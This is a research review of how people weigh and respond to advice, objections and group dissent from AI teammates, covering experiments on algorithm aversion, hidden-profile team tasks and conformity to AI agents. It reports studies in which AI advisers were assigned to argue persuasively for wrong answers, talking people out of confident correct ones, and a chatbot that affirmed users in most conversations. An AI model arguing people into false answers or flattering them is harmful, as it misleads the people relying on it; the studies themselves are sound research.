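Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first guess. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some read that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they read that it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they read that it came from people.

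People also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as human when they forecast where songs would place in the charts (0.37 compared with 0.21) and when they guessed how much one stranger would like another (0.38 compared with 0.26). When Logg and colleagues described the experiment on strangers to 119 specialist researchers, the researchers predicted on average that human advice would get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 11 points less.

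In those three experiments, the human source was a crowd of earlier participants. When the label named a single other participant instead, the gap stayed about the same (0.50 for the algorithm and 0.35 for the person).

Another experiment by Logg and colleagues, with 671 participants, shows that people can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. One group received the estimate of a person picked at random from 314, and the other received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. The best weight for one random person's advice is about 0.5, and the researchers put the best weight for the pooled estimate at 1. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell short of the best weight by 0.26 with the person and 0.66 with the algorithm.

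Seventy national security professionals, nearly all of whom worked for or with the US government, relied little on advice when they estimated the man's weight and made three forecasts, whether the advice was labeled as human or algorithmic. Members of the public relied more on the algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' as a result. Other experts, such as captains and surgeons, may be similar, in which case the source of a challenge would matter less than their reluctance to take advice from anyone.

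### How both results can be true

The experiments differ in whether participants saw how accurate the algorithm had been. Logg and colleagues never showed them. Dietvorst and colleagues showed some participants but not others, and those who saw no results either preferred the model to the human forecaster or were roughly indifferent. Together, the two papers suggest that people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and become less willing after watching it make mistakes.

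The studies also differ in what they compared the machine with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without performance information and asked participants which estimate should determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own judgment, which human advisers also face.

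Finally, a bet is all or nothing, while someone revising an estimate can move part of the way toward the advice. A person who has lost some faith in a model might stop betting on it but still give its advice a weight of 0.4.

Seeing an algorithm's errors does not always turn people against it. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reports two preregistered studies in which participants received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect. They still gave its advice more weight than identical advice with a human label. In contrast, Al Hussari, Brück and colleagues varied both the source and the quality of advice, and found that people discounted an algorithm's advice more than a person's and that the algorithm had a worse reputation. Mistakes can evidently reduce a machine's influence, but by how much seems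 to depend on the task and on how people use the advice.

### Capability and personalization

The largest attempt to reconcile these findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. It tests the idea that people choosing between an AI and a human consider whether the AI is more capable than a person at the task, and whether the task requires attention to somebody's individual circumstances.

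This framework predicts that people will favour the AI only if they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personalization. When both conditions held, people favoured the AI by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In the other cases, they favoured humans by an average of about half a standard deviation (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

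A warning about low airspeed probably meets both conditions, since most people would expect a machine to read airspeed well and the reading doesn't depend on who is flying. A warning that the captain seems too tired to land would probably meet neither. If the framework applies to challenges, a crew could readily accept the airspeed warning from an agent but resent the one about fatigue.

Results vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis without eight outliers and gives an 80% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true effect in four out of five new studies. Even for tasks that meet both conditions, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could easily find no preference or a slight aversion. The supplement also reports that ratings of how analytical or emotional a task is did not explain the results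 as well as the two conditions did.

The studies it pools cover a wide range of situations, including job interviews, news articles, self-driving cars and restaurant service. The newest date from 2022, before most people had used a capable language model. The framework may well outlast those results, but the first condition depends on what people believe machines can do, and many of those beliefs must have changed since.

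A second meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people who only judge advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. The first group rated human and AI content about equally, but the second preferred human advice. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but were more likely to adopt the human's. The preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance, which may be why Logg's participants, who were guessing strangers' weights and song rankings, did not show it. The *Psychological Bulletin* analysis also found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. A person who is challenged has to decide whether to follow the advice, so studies in which people only rate a machine's advice probably overstate how readily they would follow it.

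These preferences can change. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest overall effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting worked best (0.55). The researchers suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or presenting the task as more objective.

### What the label changes

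If people use the label to judge the quality of advice, its effect should reverse when they think humans are better at the task. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested people on dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice with a small icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. The advice was the same under both icons, and everyone read that its source was 80% accurate. The researchers counted how often people moved the slider by more than a small minimum.

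| Task | Who participants thought was better | Moved after "AI" advice | Moved after "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Cities | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Incomes | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm | Humans | 34.0% | 39.8% |

The label made a difference of about six percentage points, favoring whichever source people thought was better at the task. Among people whose answers changed, it had no detectable effect on how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use it, and that the source affects only the first decision. This matters for challenges because people who reject a challenge at the first step don't consider it further.

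The effect also fits a broader result from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 samples to get the average weight of 0.39 for advice in general. Of the characteristics it examined, only information suggesting how good the adviser was predicted the weight independently of the others. An "AI" label may be another piece of such information.

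Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions, then gave them advice from an AI model. The dermatologists changed their answers 29.7% of the time when they thought the advice came from an AI and 29.8% when they thought it came from a person. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers. The sample is small, and the researchers note that doctors usually get human advice from a colleague they know and trust, not from an anonymous icon.

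Newer comparisons have also found small differences in behaviour. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations with ChatGPT-5.5 to live conversations with another participant. People entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. They rated the chatbot as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.98 and 0.92), but average donations did not differ significantly between the chatbot (£25.80), human adviser (£28.30) and no-adviser (£30.40) conditions.

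This may be partly because the chatbot didn't suggest anything very different. When Maier and colleagues had the model make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 in all 20 trials. But in conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and outright challenges were almost absent from both (0% and 3%). A chatbot with no instructions to object seems to go along with people, so we can learn little from studies of such chatbots about how people respond to objections.

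### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

An adviser's influence is only useful if people can tell when to accept its advice. Berger and colleagues found that people judged this poorly and usually kept their own answer even when the AI's was right. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that presenting the advice better may not help much.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much detail and explanation accompanied an AI's advice, which was correct in three quarters of trials. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time in one condition and 77.4% in another, but they also followed wrong advice more often (56.2% and 64.6%). The richer presentations made people more compliant without making them noticeably better at telling correct advice from wrong, since the gap between the two rates was 11.6 percentage points in the first condition and 12.8 in the second. Both rates include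 trials in which people may have agreed with the AI anyway.

Agreement between advisers has a stronger effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even when one was right. Teams failed to follow good advice more often than they followed bad advice. But when both systems agreed on a wrong answer, the share of initially correct teams that abandoned their answer rose from 1.7% to more than 10%. Two AI agents that object together may therefore be much more persuasive than one, which is a problem if they tend to make the same mistakes.

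People can also rely on AI far too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. When they had access to AI advice, most of which was wrong, they almost never declined. Without financial incentives, 27.5% of the answers from people with AI access were correct, compared with 75.9% for people without it, yet those with access were more confident. They also answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying for accuracy reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

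This looks inconsistent with Berger's finding that people resist AI advice, but the difference is probably whether people have already committed to an answer. Berger and colleagues counted cases in which a person's own answer conflicted with the AI's, whereas people who would otherwise say "I don't know" have no answer to defend. Someone whose view is challenged normally has one.

To get around this difficulty, Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge a case separately and that, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It did worse than advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person decided against the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while advised people kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. The method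 also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, which an office reviewing scans could probably arrange more easily than a crew on final approach.

### An adviser that argues back

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closest to testing a challenge. Participants answered 30 questions, mainly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions in a text chat with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer.

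Over the first four questions, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some of the experiments, right half the time. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI then argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded made a mistake.

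| AI's earlier record | Persuaded, with feedback on earlier answers | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The AI's record mattered a great deal when people knew that record. Without feedback, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and people apparently learned nothing useful from four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong.

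Some participants in the same experiment saw only a one-line message saying that the other answer was correct. This persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An agent that can give reasons and answer questions is thus much more persuasive than one that only contradicts people, even when its reasons are bad.

In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people more often than human participants doing the same job (83% compared with 65%). This doesn't show that the label caused the difference, because the model and the humans wrote their own arguments, and the model's may have been better. The result does show that a machine can be more persuasive than a human when arguing against someone's stated answer.

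A good record also helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers. But that experiment compared advisers with good records to advisers that had been right only half the time, so people may have punished the AI more for its mistakes, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. Jones and colleagues found elsewhere that reliance on the AI tended to start high and fall as people saw errors, which suggests punishment for mistakes more than a slow growth of trust.

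People in these conversations had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. The first two experiments opened with questions on which participants were confident, before the AI had a track record. When the AI disagreed with them on these questions, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On questions where participants had little idea of the answer, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones. A navigator who knows the route well may therefore be much better placed to judge an objection than one who is guessing.

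### From advice to challenges

These experiments differ from a challenge in a cockpit or an operating theatre. Participants expected advice because it was part of the task, and in Jones's experiments they started the conversation themselves. They could also change their answers privately and without penalty, unlike a captain whose crew is listening.

Confidence should affect how people respond to challenges, as it affects how they respond to advice. Vodrahalli et al. and Jones et al. both found that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to change it. People carrying out a plan have usually become fairly sure of it, so challenges from an AI or a human should succeed less often than advice given beforehand. Perceived competence should matter too, since a crew has at least as much reason to consider whether an objector knows the subject as a study participant has to consider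 whether an adviser does. People will probably also remain poor at telling good objections from bad ones when they lack the knowledge to check them.

The direction of the label effect is less certain. Appreciation of algorithms was weakest when the algorithm competed with people's own judgment, as a challenge always does. Logg's participants also chose between the algorithm and themselves before making an estimate, so they had nothing to retract. Even so, 66% chose the algorithm, and Jones's participants often gave way to an AI after committing to an answer. Neither result rules out a stronger reaction to an uninvited correction.

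The effect of past mistakes might well be larger for challenges, because people can rarely judge a challenger's record fairly. If a crew heeds a warning and abandons a landing, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. If the crew ignores the warning, it will probably land safely, because most risky landings end safely, and a sound warning will then look like a false alarm. Over time, a good challenger could come to seem unreliable. This would happen to human colleagues too, but if people lose confidence in machines faster, the effect would be greater for an AI agent.

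Switching rates are a better guide than weights to how people would respond to a challenge from an AI teammate. The weights should not be used to predict how many people would heed one, since a weight of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of people would abandon a landing if a machine told them to. But the switching rates, like the weights, come mostly from people working alone on questions set by an experimenter.

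## Does what an AI teammate says enter the team's discussion?

A team has to notice an AI teammate's challenge before it can heed it. But people who notice a remark may adopt its wording without believing it, or discuss it at length and then decide as they would have anyway. Researchers have measured attention, wording and decisions, but seldom in the same experiment. Almost all their evidence is about shared information, hints and general conversation rather than outright objections.

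### Facts that only one member holds

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985. Each group member holds facts that the others lack, and the best option becomes apparent only when the group pools these facts.

Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All three know Ana's three strengths and one of Ben's four. Each also knows one more of Ben's strengths that the other two don't. Each person therefore sees three strengths for Ana and two for Ben, so all three would vote for Ana. But together they know all four of Ben's strengths, which make him the better choice.

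Neither voting nor averaging people's preferences solves such a task (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2025). Talking doesn't reliably solve it either, because discussions tend to reinforce what everyone already knows, according to *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022). One likely reason is that nobody else can confirm a fact that only one person knows.

Someone who mentions a private fact about Ben gives evidence against the group's favourite. This is milder than a challenge, but a team that ignores the fact would probably also ignore a challenge based on it.

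### An AI member with some or all of the facts

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, added an AI to a task of this kind. They had 215 students, in 81 teams, act as airline committees choosing a pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad.

Everyone knew the same 16 of these 40 facts, and those 16 made Gamma look weak. The other 24 were private, with eight in each of three information profiles. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their facts and up to 30 minutes to discuss them face to face.

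The researchers compared three ways of distributing the knowledge. In the first, three people had one profile each. The second added a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5, which had all 40 facts. In the third, Alex replaced one of the people and had only that person's profile. They introduced Alex as part of the team but didn't say how much information it had, and people typed their questions to it on a laptop.

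| | Three people | Three people and a fully informed AI | Two people and a partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

The fully informed Alex more than doubled the success rate. It recommended Gamma, the correct choice, so every team that succeeded also followed its advice, and some may have done so without working through the facts. In these teams, success did not detectably depend on whether anyone had preferred Gamma beforehand, which suggests that Alex changed many people's minds. But no team had a fully informed human member, so we can't tell from this result whether people would have listened to a colleague more.

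The partly informed Alex allows a better comparison because it took one person's place and held the facts that person would have held. Per person, teams discussed those facts about three times as much as when a human held them (1.01 compared with 0.34 on the researchers' index). Part of that gap arises because the total for teams with Alex was divided among only two people, but the total itself was still about twice as high. Alex could also recite its facts on request and leave them on the screen, while a person had to remember them.

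The extra discussion didn't lead to better decisions. These teams chose Gamma, the right candidate, about as often as all-human teams did, and scarcely more often than they would have by guessing. All eight that succeeded included someone who had preferred Gamma from the start, as did six of the seven successful all-human teams. Teams without such a member seldom chose Gamma, whether a person or a machine supplied the private facts.

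Zercher and colleagues argue that adding the AI created new imbalances. People questioned the partly informed Alex more than the fully informed one and asked it for a recommendation more often. They also had it repeat its facts more, but made no better use of them, and they trusted it slightly less (3.21 versus 3.47 on a five-point scale). In teams with the partly informed Alex, discussion leaned toward Alex's private facts over those of its human teammates, although only one of the two differences was statistically reliable.

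The researchers' explanation is that nobody could confirm what the partly informed Alex said, whereas at least one teammate could confirm each fact the fully informed Alex gave. The videos seem to support this, since private facts surprised teams more when they came from Alex than when they came from a person. But the researchers measured trust only after the decision, and the difference was small, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure trust explains.

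Rejecting Alex's advice does not show prejudice either. The partly informed Alex recommended a wrong candidate because it had only one profile to work from. Teams followed its recommendation in 41% of cases, compared with 79% for the fully informed version, and they should have followed it even less often. Their mistake was failing to combine Alex's facts with their own.

In their final decisions, teams showed no sign of giving less weight to an AI than to a colleague with the same facts. But the experiment had so few teams that it could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points in either direction. It also tested an AI that people had to consult, whereas a teammate meant to give warnings would have to speak without being asked.

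### An AI that prompts people to share

An AI can also change a discussion without contributing any facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three used an online chat to choose among candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, a system based on GPT-5 followed the conversation and intervened when it judged this would help. It could summarise what people had said, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or raise an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no information about the candidates beyond what people wrote.

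The system raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, and the figure was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. It did this without having the answer, whereas Alex, which had some useful facts, made no difference. The newer model may explain some of the contrast. The source of the facts may also matter, since here every private fact came from a person.

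But better sharing can't be the whole explanation. Each group held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without the system mentioned 1.7 of them on average, compared with 2.3 when the system wrote to everyone and 1.9 when it wrote privately. The difference between 1.9 and 1.7 was not reliable, yet the groups in which the system wrote privately did just as well as the others.

The definition of success may account for part of the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the system were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of them may have improved by turning a two-to-one majority for the right candidate into full agreement. Córdova and colleagues also tested the three kinds of message together, so we can't tell how much the dissenting ones contributed.

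### Attention and wording

*Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that people notice what an AI says. Twenty teams of three or four people had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests by working out which patterns of gems went with which curse. A voice introduced as the "AI Puzzle Master" interrupted at set times with recorded clues. The clues were helpful for some teams and misleading for others, and the voice was either an actor's or generated by a text-to-speech program.

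Teams were about 1.5 times as likely to discuss an object just after the AI mentioned it as at other times. The researchers compared each mentioned object with objects the AI had not mentioned during the same stretch of conversation, which makes it unlikely that the team would have discussed the object anyway. The effect did not differ significantly between good and bad clues or between human and robotic voices. But each combination of clue quality and voice had only five teams, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

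Whether teams adopted the AI's wording depended on the quality of its clues and on its voice. For the main objects in the puzzle, the share of mentions that used the AI's term rose by about 15 percentage points when the clues were helpful and the voice was human. It rose by about 6 points when the clues were helpful and the voice was robotic, and hardly at all when the clues were misleading and the voice was robotic. For background objects such as the gems, the share rose in teams given misleading clues and fell in teams given helpful ones.

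The words a team uses may have little to do with whether it believes the clues, as two teams show. One had been calling the gems "diamonds" but switched to "gems" after a misleading clue used that word. When the next clue contradicted a pattern the team had begun to see, one member suggested that the clues were meant to throw them off, and another replied that they had to trust the Puzzle Master. A second team had good clues and trusted them, but kept saying "heartbreak" for what the AI called "quadruple bypass".

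The second clue to the first team was close to a false challenge, because it contradicted the team's working answer. Zvelebilova and colleagues didn't count how often teams accepted or rejected such clues, so their results cover attention and wording but not whether teams changed their decisions. The results do suggest that an AI can direct people's attention even when they distrust it. If an agent that a crew considered unreliable mentioned the airspeed, somebody might well look at the dial. If the crew then reconsidered the approach as a result, they would have heeded the warning.

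The experiment didn't include a human Puzzle Master, and people stuck on a hard puzzle have good reason to discuss any clue. In a later version of the work, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) say that a static sheet of instructions would probably have a similar influence. The figure of 1.5 therefore shows that people don't ignore an AI's remarks, but not whether they would have paid more attention to a colleague's.

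The later version adds an experiment in which 97 people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. In interviews afterwards, participants' utterances shared an average of 3.00 words with what their own chatbot had written and 2.79 words with what a chatbot of the other style had written to someone else, a difference of roughly one word in every five utterances. People can evidently keep using an AI's wording after the conversation ends, though the effect is small and doesn't show that anyone's judgment changed.

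### How much the AI says, and how much it adds

An AI teammate can talk more than anyone else on the team. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI agent controlling thrust spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, but teams with the AI talked less overall than all-human teams. Humans don't always say less when an AI joins. The students in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) wrote about as many messages with a supportive or contrarian AI as without one (medians of 12, 11 and 10, respectively), and they shared the conversation about as equally in each case.

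*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a trial that Nixon and colleagues published in July 2026, had a less encouraging result. The trial compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students, according to Graffius (2026) in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was a small Google model with a fixed personality and the nickname "Clever Lamarr".

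The researchers analysed how each message's content related to the rest of the conversation. The AI talked the most and stayed closest to its own earlier messages, but it added the least new information. Students in the mixed teams were less responsive to one another than those in all-human teams, and they reported less belonging and lower status. Students in the mixed teams also felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

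If students had also ignored much of what the AI wrote, that alone would not have shown a bias against machines. Suppose an AI sends 40 messages and a student sends 20, and each makes ten new points. Teammates who respond to every new point and nothing else will respond to a quarter of the AI's messages and half of the student's. The lower response rate would suggest that they discounted the AI, even though they treated both the same way.

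If people in the trial took up little of what this AI said, the better explanation seems to be that they responded fairly to its content, since it added so little. But a remark can deserve attention without adding new information. The flight engineer's later warnings on Kalitta 808 added little that was new, but they mattered more as the danger grew. A speaker may also repeat a point because nobody answered it, so low novelty may partly result from being ignored. Separating these possibilities would require checking whether people responded to each new point when it first appeared.

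Graffius also objects to drawing broad conclusions from the trial. The model was limited to very short messages, and the mixed teams had one fewer human, which by itself changes how people participate. There was also no strong measure of decision quality, so the trial shows how one talkative agent affected a conversation, but not whether it made the teams' decisions worse.

In a different experiment, Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, compared how team members responded to human and AI messages. In 37 teams, two people worked with GPT-4o on a Moon survival task. The researchers scored idea uptake by how similar in meaning the next few messages from other members were to a given message, after subtracting the similarity expected from a shared topic. They scored endorsement by counting phrases such as "good idea" soon afterwards, giving quicker replies more weight.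 AI messages scored lower than human messages on both uptake (0.05 compared with 0.11) and endorsement (0.25 compared with 0.84).

The comparison behind these apparently large discounts is uneven. The AI was one of the two members who could respond to a student's message, and it often used words of agreement, while only students could respond to the AI's messages. Much of the gap in endorsement may therefore come from how readily the AI agreed with people. Counting only human replies in both cases would be fairer.

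The scores also performed poorly when Choi and Nixon tested them on artificial conversations in which two speakers ignored the ideas of a third. Neither score clearly picked out the ignored speaker. A reply such as "Idea A doesn't matter" resembles the idea it dismisses, so the scores count it as uptake. Choi and Nixon also propose that people may accept an AI's suggestion without discussing it further. The AI could then score low even if it had a large influence on the decision. The analysis did not measure that influence.

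Whether people respond to an AI also depends on how they encounter it. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held discussions on video calls with a voice agent. In one arrangement the agent appeared at the table and could speak at any time, in another it waited at the side to be invited in, and in a third people had to visit it in a private room. When the agent shared their space, pairs examined its contributions more critically, but they also felt pressed to engage with it out of politeness, which gave it more chances to influence them.

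With the private room, each person decided which of the agent's points to bring back to the discussion. People used the agent to strengthen their own side, and did not notice it persuading them because it seemed to confirm what they already thought. The rest of the team then hears the agent's objection from a human colleague, and may not know that an AI suggested it.

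## Do people give way when an AI group member disagrees with them?

An AI that openly disagrees with someone comes closer to challenging them than one that shares facts or answers questions. But in most experiments on such disagreement, people were defending an opinion or an answer to a question, not a plan their team was about to carry out. Most of the experiments also varied the number or arrangement of the AIs without testing the same disagreement from humans. They can show whether people give way to AIs, but rarely whether they would have given way to human colleagues more often.

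### How groups change people's minds

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after the rest of their group, who were secretly working with him, had all given the same wrong answer. According to the summary in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), people followed the group on about a third of these trials, and roughly three quarters of them gave in at least once. The pressure peaked with a majority of three, and it weakened if even one other person sided with the participant.

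Psychologists distinguish two reasons people give in to a group. One is normative influence, in which people want to fit in or avoid exclusion. Someone who gives in only for this reason is complying, and may go back to their own view once the group has left. The other is informational influence, in which people take what others think as evidence about what is true, and so may change their private belief.

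Serge Moscovici studied how minorities influence majorities. When a minority kept calling blue slides green, the others also said green on only about 8% of trials. Moscovici argued that a consistent minority influences people slowly, by making them examine the question itself instead of comparing themselves with the group. The result is conversion, a change of private belief that may appear late but tends to last. A single AI on a team of people is also a minority, so counting only the people who give way immediately might miss some of its influence.

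Several AIs can also form a majority, but their agreement may be much weaker evidence than agreement among people. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent and all three agree, the odds that they are right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If they are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for one adviser. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that anyone can easily set up many agents that draw on the same data. It is therefore reasonable to be no more convinced by five such agents than by one.

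Before language models, researchers ran conformity experiments with simpler computer agents and with robots. Lee and Lee report that a single computer agent could get people to conform, but that results with groups of robots were mixed. Robots acting in unison could make people feel more pressure, but people didn't always conform. People were more likely to conform if they trusted the robots, and they saw the robots as a group only when there were at least three. We can't tell from these findings whether people resist machines more than humans. That would require putting a human group through the same procedure.

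### One, three or five agents

Song and colleagues had 94 people join one, three or five AI agents in discussing whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other. Everyone read the same scripted arguments in the same order, either from one agent or from several taking turns, so any difference should come from the number of apparent speakers. Participants knew the speakers were AIs, but the agents' names and cartoon faces may have made them seem more like a group of people.

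When one agent disagreed, people moved away from its position by an average of 0.16 points on a six-point scale, too little to distinguish from no movement. When three agents made the same case, people moved toward their position by 0.51 points, reliably more than with one. Five agents did not produce a reliably larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents put so much pressure on people that some resisted to protect their freedom to choose.

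The evidence for a peak at three agents is weak, although that explanation for it is plausible. The researchers report no reliable difference between three agents and five, and each group had only about 30 people. Participants' own accounts also showed no peak at three, as the share who said that opposing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five. The groups differed reliably on video games but not on self-driving cars.

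The share of people who described feeling pressure to agree also rose, from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five, although that 20% was only six people. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. People with more agents did not report relying more on the agents' opinions as information, and they were about as likely as people with fewer agents to find the opposing arguments convincing. So the extra agents seem to have added normative influence but not informational influence.

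Part of that pressure may have come from a separate AI host, which introduced each topic and sometimes remarked that the other agents all agreed. These remarks made one participant feel like an outsider. For both one agent and five, the paper gives the same average pressure rating, to three decimal places, whether the agents agreed or disagreed with the participant, so one set is probably a copying error.

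One agent alone failed to sway anyone in Song's study, but in experiments by Jones and colleagues, a single AI often talked people out of answers they were sure of. The results may differ because Jones's AI answered people's points as they made them, on questions with correct answers, while Song's agents read from a script about matters on which reasonable people differ. An AI teammate that objects to a fuel calculation would be more like Jones's AI.

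### Dissent that persists or spreads

Lee and Lee compared both kinds of question in one experiment. They had 127 people discuss a value judgment, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and a factual statement, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Each discussion had four rounds and included three agents based on GPT-4o. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after each round.

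| Arrangement | What the agents did | Switched sides at least once on facts | Switched sides at least once on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All three opposed the participant throughout | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Minority | One opposed the participant and two supported them | 25.6% | 9.3% |
| Spreading dissent | One opposed at first, a second joined in round three and the last in round four | 37.2% | 9.3% |

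The type of question mattered far more than the arrangement. People seldom changed sides on questions of value, whatever the agents did. With only about 40 people in each arrangement, the three rates on questions of fact did not differ reliably (p = .14), despite the gap between 46% and 26%.

Lee and Lee did find that, on factual questions, people facing a majority of three unanimous AIs moved farther from their original opinion than people in the other arrangements. By the last round, they had moved about three quarters of a standard deviation farther than people facing a lone dissenter. However, this measure counts movement in either direction. Of the people facing a majority, 24% stayed closer to the agents' side than they had started, 17% stayed farther from it, and 59% were closer at some points and farther at others. The majority shifted people's opinions more, but it did not reliably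 move them closer to the agents' side than the other arrangements did.

The evidence for conversion is weaker. On facts, 33% of people with a lone dissenter stayed closer to its side throughout, compared with 24% of those facing a majority. Lee and Lee see this as consistent with the deeper change that Moscovici described, but the percentages represent just 14 and 10 people. Participants' own ratings of how far they had complied or changed their beliefs did not differ between arrangements. Each task lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody checked later whether the changes had persisted, which is the best way to tell conversion from compliance.

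Some people heeded the lone dissenter in the broad sense that they examined the question again. One said it had forced them to reconsider their reasoning, and another checked facts because it kept disagreeing. People found exact dates and definitions persuasive, but saw vague or repeated objections as stubbornness. An AI teammate that repeats "this is unsafe" would probably do better to add the reading that led to the warning.

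Lee and Lee also conclude that people trusted the lone dissenter more than the unanimous majority. But the trust scores for the lone-dissenter arrangement average the dissenter's ratings with those of the two agents that supported the participant, and the dissenter's were, if anything, slightly lower. People may simply have liked having two agents agree with them.

When dissent spread from one agent to all three, some participants took this as a sign that they had missed something. On factual questions, they finished more confident in their opinions than people who had faced a lone dissenter throughout. Others were confused when the agents suddenly changed sides. The agents switched because the researchers had changed the agents' instructions, so anyone who treated the switch as new evidence was mistaken.

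It is also unclear whether the agents always played their parts. Lee and Lee quote a participant in the majority arrangement who said that all the AIs "aligned with what I already thought", which is odd if all three were opposing that person. The experiment can't show how much people would have changed their views with human dissenters or without an opposing agent, because it tested neither.

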